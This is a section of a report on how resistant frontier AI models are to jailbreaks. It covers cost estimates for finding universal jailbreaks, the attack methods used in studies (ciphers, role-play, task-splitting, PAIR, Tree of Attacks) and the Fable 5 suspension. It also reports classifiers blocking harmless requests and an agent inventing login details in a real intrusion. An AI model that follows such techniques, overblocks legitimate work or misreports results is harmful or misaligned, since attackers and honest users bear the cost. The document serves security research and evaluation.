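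A successful answer had to comply with the request, address the attacker's actual goal and include at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Newer models often respond helpfully but leave out the dangerous part, so checking for an agreeable opening would not have been enough. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* gives the example of a model answering a question about making explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. Compared with 600 human labels, the automated graders counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

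| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. On Grok, 77% of the combinations the red-teamer chose were universal jailbreaks. They were most successful in the same domains as the random combinations, so the red-teamer's experience mainly helped to exploit weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

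These tests also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were harder to break than these, but it does show that those companies' safeguards stopped attacks that worked on other companies' flagship models. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave had until recently been pessimistic about defences against misuse.

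FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which none of these readily available techniques, alone or combined, should reliably get a model to help with the five kinds of harm. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail it. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, so passing it doesn't show that a model is secure. Developers have less excuse for failing it, because their competitors already use publicly described defences that work against the techniques it covers.

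### How to put a price on a jailbreak

In its simplest form, the cost of finding a jailbreak by random search is

expected cost = cost of testing one attack / share of attacks that work.

If each test costs $5 and 2% of attacks work, an attacker should expect to spend $250 to find one that works. By this formula, FAR.AI's results imply a cost of about $3.65 per working attack on Grok 4.5 and $5 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's full calculation is more complicated and corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other.

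If no attack works, the formula would divide by zero, but the tester can still calculate a lower limit. When a share *p* of all possible attacks work, the chance that *N* random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. After 1,000 failures, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks work, which gives

minimum cost ≈ cost per attack / (3/*N*) = total spent on testing / 3.

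The minimum cost depends on the tester's spending as well as the model's resistance. If two models stop every attack but one costs twice as much per answer, its minimum cost is twice as high. Under this simple formula, a minimum of $14,000 implies a cost of about $42 per attack, roughly ten times the figures implied for Grok and Gemini. Part of the reported hundredfold gap may come from higher testing costs or details of FAR.AI's fuller method rather than greater resistance.

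The ranking of the models is more reliable than the estimated costs, because 63 and 18 successes in 1,000 attacks are clearly different from none. Timm and colleagues also found that other ways of estimating the costs changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking. The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the work of building it.

### Hundreds of harmful answers from Claude Fable 5

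An automated study seems to contradict FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5. Its first version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), reported 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) revised these counts to 620 and 1,315 after changing the judge models. One of the original three had approved almost every answer. In the new version, an answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it that way.

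Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. PAIR and Tree of Attacks adapted their prompts to the target's answers, while PAP rewrote each request once in a persuasive form. The fourth kind disguised requests in fixed ways, such as encoding them or wrapping them in role-play. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt, counting a full PAIR or Tree of Attacks search as one attempt.

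| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 came from about 66,000 attempts. Each shows that an attack succeeded on one request, not that the same prompt would have worked on others, so none counts as a universal jailbreak. Many requests also concerned less dangerous subjects than FAR.AI's, including copyright, political propaganda and financial advice. Cybersecurity, the clearest overlap between the two studies, accounted for only six of the 620 answers. Fixed disguises almost always failed, which agrees with FAR.AI's finding that static attacks didn't work on this model.

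Franco adds that Fable 5's advantage under Tree of Attacks comes largely from declining to answer. Across Tree of Attacks and PAP, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a response, Tree of Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still resisted PAP's persuasion better when it replied, with 0.7% of answered attempts succeeding, compared with 3.1% on Opus 4.8. An empty response is also a failure for the attacker, so the unadjusted rates are a better measure of overall protection.

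A model that answers less often can be less useful to honest users. Anthropic set a larger safety margin for Fable 5's classifiers than for those on earlier models, so they allow only requests that look very clearly safe and block a larger number of harmless ones. The classifiers may have caused some of the empty responses, though Franco's results don't show the cause.

### Why the results differ

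The three sets of tests involve different attackers and different definitions of success.

| | AISI on GPT-5.6 | Timm and colleagues on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Franco on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Experts | Random combinations, and others chosen by one red-teamer | Attacker model, plus fixed disguises |
| Adapts to the target's answers | Yes | No | In PAIR and Tree of Attacks only |
| Access | Policy wording, classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning | Ordinary programming interface | Ordinary programming interface |
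| Subject | Cyber | Weapons and cyber | Ten broad categories |
| Success | One attack works across many requests | One attack works on at least 75% of a domain | One harmful answer to one request |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None among 1,500 attacks | 620 harmful answers |

AISI's experts could study each refusal and change their approach, while FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same whatever the target did. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, including AISI's automated attack on classifiers, because of their cost, but acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The safeguards may also have changed between the tests. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on fixing the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch.

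The results are compatible, because GPT-5.6 can resist someone who tries many combinations of known techniques and still fail against an expert with inside information. Neither test shows how long that expert would need without it.

Companies and outside researchers can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, a researcher claimed to have broken the model's safety controls soon after launch, and Anthropic replied that the technique had not bypassed its safety classifiers. Both could be right if the model gave answers that its safety training should have prevented but the classifiers don't cover.

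A lack of public jailbreaks is also only weak evidence that a model is secure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that searching for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. Developers judge the reports they receive and have an incentive to play down the severity of the flaws reported.

### Uneven progress

Robustness can improve in one domain while getting worse in others. The FAR.AI red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. Grok's score on a security index from the security company F5 also fell, from 70.28 for version 4.3 to 45.20 for version 4.5, according to F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*. The 4.5 score was the lowest on the list, even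 though 4.5 was the more capable model.

F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31. If the index is a good measure, a developer can move from last place to near the top within a few versions. This would fit AISI's view that robustness depends mainly on how much work a company puts into it.

Gains in robustness can also disappear in a later model. The combined success rate of the two attacks that Franco ran against all three Claude models fell from 5.8% on Opus 4.8 to 2.7% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the increase. But on child-safety requests, Tree of Attacks succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

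Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports a clearer improvement in tests by the AI security company 0DIN. The company found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing. Developers can fix or train against jailbreaks they know about, so the decline is better evidence of resistance to old attacks than to new ones.

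Progress also varies by subject. AISI has seen safeguards improve most against biological misuse, and often finds jailbreaks much more easily in other areas. Some safeguards cover only particular dangers, and a subject with fewer legitimate uses is easier to block without disrupting honest work. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the harmful cases in its biology tests and 80.6% in its cyber tests, though the two test sets differ, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

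Open-weight models have improved least, partly because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 0.03 points of Claude Opus 5 on F5's August jailbreak index, but anyone who downloads it can still remove its safeguards. AISI reports early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills, though it is unclear how precisely this works in practice.

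In its trends report, AISI estimated that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on closed models may therefore only delay wide access to dangerous capabilities. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare other protections.

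## How much does a successful jailbreak give an attacker?

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on the quality of the answer and on what other tools could already provide. The attack success rate (ASR) measures only how often a model complies, and a compliant answer may be wrong, too vague to use or no better than a web search.

### Answers that comply but don't help

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a test that scores a model's ability to help as well as its willingness. A language-model judge records whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The judge's instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), tell it to give the higher mark when in doubt.

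Suppose a tester averages the two ratings and rescales the result to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with two 5s scores 1, a vague but fairly convincing one with a 2 for specificity and a 4 for convincingness scores 0.5, and an empty one with two 1s scores 0. A judge that only looked for refusals would count all three as successes.

Earlier automated judges reported far more success than human readers did, partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. The StrongREJECT study applied jailbreaks to models that would have answered harmful requests anyway, and to ordinary exam questions. Performance fell in both cases, which points to the altered prompts as the cause rather than any remaining reluctance to help. The StrongREJECT judge's scores matched human ratings much more closely than those of older judges, but it still can't verify every detail, and convincing, specific instructions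 can fail because of one wrong quantity.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. For Llama 3.1 models, they created the refusals with a system prompt or further training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's existing safety training would trigger the refusals. Strange wording might confuse a model even without a jailbreak, so they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. They kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

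They define the loss of quality as

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy,

where the accuracy after the jailbreak excludes refusals. If a model normally solves 90% of problems and a jailbroken one solves 60% of those it attempts, the tax is one-third.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly, while attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt, such as PAIR and Tree of Attacks, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The researchers had told the attacker model in Tree of Attacks to leave the core of each question unchanged, so changes to the surrounding text can apparently cause much of the loss. The best attacks recovered almost all of the original accuracy, so damage from the refusal training can't explain the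 losses.

An attack can therefore have a high ASR and still be poor. If a model has a baseline accuracy of 90%, an attack that gets past 95% of refusals but has a tax of 92% produces correct answers to about 7% of the questions. An attack that gets past only half of the refusals, with no tax, produces correct answers to 45%.

### More capable models lose less

AISI's universal jailbreaks have to leave a model nearly as accurate as one without safeguards, so experts can evidently find attacks that cause little loss of accuracy when they look for them.

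In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy newer Anthropic models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five sets of biology and general science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable one, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. On four of the five sets, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 nearly matched its predecessor, Opus 4.5, running without a jailbreak.

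Nineteen of the jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, which the model had to decode before it could answer. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, which explains much of the difference between large and small models. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall.

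With some ciphers, the attacker had to choose between evading Anthropic's classifiers and getting good answers. One cipher evaded them on 52–92% of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, but reduced accuracy by about a third. AISI's automated attack on classifiers avoided this trade-off. It evaded them on 92–100% of the prompts, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers any worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

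That advice is sound, although the tests may understate the loss. All the questions were multiple choice, and with four options, random guessing still gets 25% right. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and reported the best result, but an attacker who doesn't know the answers can't identify the best way so easily. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. But jailbreaks don't always reduce performance on long tasks, as OpenAI's CyberGym test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

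### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Even a correct answer adds little if the attacker could have got it from another model. In June 2026, a dispute over this point took one of the most capable commercial models out of use for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the US government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

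On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

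The directive gave no details of the threat. Axios' sources said the government was concerned about access to parts of Mythos that endangered national security. One official said that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

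Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that models such as GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a finding like this, almost all new releases would stop.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so some users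 may still get the answer from that model unless it refuses.

### Was it a serious jailbreak?

Anthropic's case depends partly on the wide safety margin of Fable 5's classifiers, which block some requests that are probably harmless. Getting one of these requests past the classifiers is a jailbreak by the usual definition, because the model does something its safeguards were set to prevent, but it may not give an attacker anything they need.

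The company's strongest evidence came from repeating the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't already get. But the government would have needed to know whether the same technique could draw more dangerous work out of Fable 5 on other software, and these tests don't rule that out.

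Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and every model needs to answer them so that defenders can keep up with attackers. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

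Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more cautious about narrow jailbreaks in general and consider them dangerous on high-risk subjects. A technique that works only for finding software flaws is narrow, but one serious flaw in a widely used program could affect millions of computers.

### Two scales for rating severity

The dispute was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners that included Amazon. It runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer adds up scores for four things:

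- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The score for capability gain falls if only some of the answers are correct and an expert has to pick them out. If the jailbreak offers no capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and the reviewer stops there. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers might raise the level if a narrow technique has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.

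Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same result would rate CJS-0 today.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. It scores four components from 0 to 3. The table describes the lowest and highest scores for each component, based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

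| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable at cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without redesigning the jailbreak |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by someone with a lot of expertise | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
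| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope together measure severity, while the two "ease" scores measure likelihood. The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain also limits how far the other components can move it. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through their normal policies and security practices. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

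The same jailbreak can meet the definitions of both 0 and 3 for capability gain. An attack on a weak model might recover all of the model's capabilities but give the attacker only what better models already offer for free. The Forum emphasises what a jailbreak adds, which suggests that the score should be 0.

Both scales separate how widely a jailbreak works from how dangerous it is. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, classes the early DAN prompt as universal because people could add it to almost any request. It was also easy to find and use. But the first version of ChatGPT probably gave skilled attackers little help they couldn't get elsewhere, so DAN's capability gain would have been low.

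### Scoring an invented jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak gets a new commercial model to find serious flaws in many companies' software. No free tool can find these flaws, but the jailbroken model finds them less reliably than it would without safeguards. The jailbreak doesn't help with any other kind of cyberattack. A research team found it after months of expensive work, but a competent programmer can use it with some guidance.

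The table shows how the jailbreak scores on the Forum's scale when it is new, after somebody posts it online, and after freely available models learn to find the same flaws.

| Component | New | Posted online | Free models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 6, but limited by the zero for capability gain |

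The 1s and 2s are judgement calls, and two reviewers could reasonably differ by a point. Publication makes the jailbreak more urgent, even though the model's answers don't change. Once free models can do the same work, the zero for capability gain overrides the rest of the total. AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which suggests this could happen within a year.

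The scale measures how much harm a developer could prevent by fixing this particular jailbreak, which helps in deciding what to repair first. The score can fall without the world becoming safer. By the final column, anybody can find these flaws without a jailbreak, so the overall danger may be greater than when the technique was new.

Adding scores can also hide important differences, because a very powerful technique that is hard to find and use might have the same total as a weak one that anyone can copy. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level in such cases, though this brings back some of the disagreement that a common scale is meant to reduce.

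If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak would have given no capability gain and been rated CJS-0. If the same technique could have found flaws that other models could not, the rating would have been higher. Settling that question would take further tests, and both sides could have used the scale to decide what to test. It matters who does the scoring, because Anthropic helped to write the scale, which would probably classify its own incident as minor.

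### What criminals have used

Well-known cases of real misuse involved fairly simple jailbreaks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a security company with defensive tests. Claude carried out most of the operation, but it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

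Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that hackers had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success. In a report that November, they described a China-linked attacker who got help from Gemini after claiming to be taking part in a hacking competition.

Role-play and dividing a task into harmless steps are established jailbreak techniques. None of these reports describes gradient-based suffixes, attacker models trained to write jailbreaks, optimised images or automated searches against classifiers. Attackers have used jailbreaks in serious operations, but these cases provide no evidence that the most sophisticated methods have spread beyond research.

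These company reports are also weak evidence that nobody uses such methods, because companies can report only what they detect on their own services. They can't detect any search for jailbreaks that an attacker runs on a private copy of an open-weight model.

Attackers often have easier options, such as removing the refusals from an open-weight model or choosing a commercial model with weaker safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a web search. The damage also depends on what the model can access. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. A simple trick that works on an agent with access to customer records can do more harm than a sophisticated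 attack on a chatbot that can only write text.
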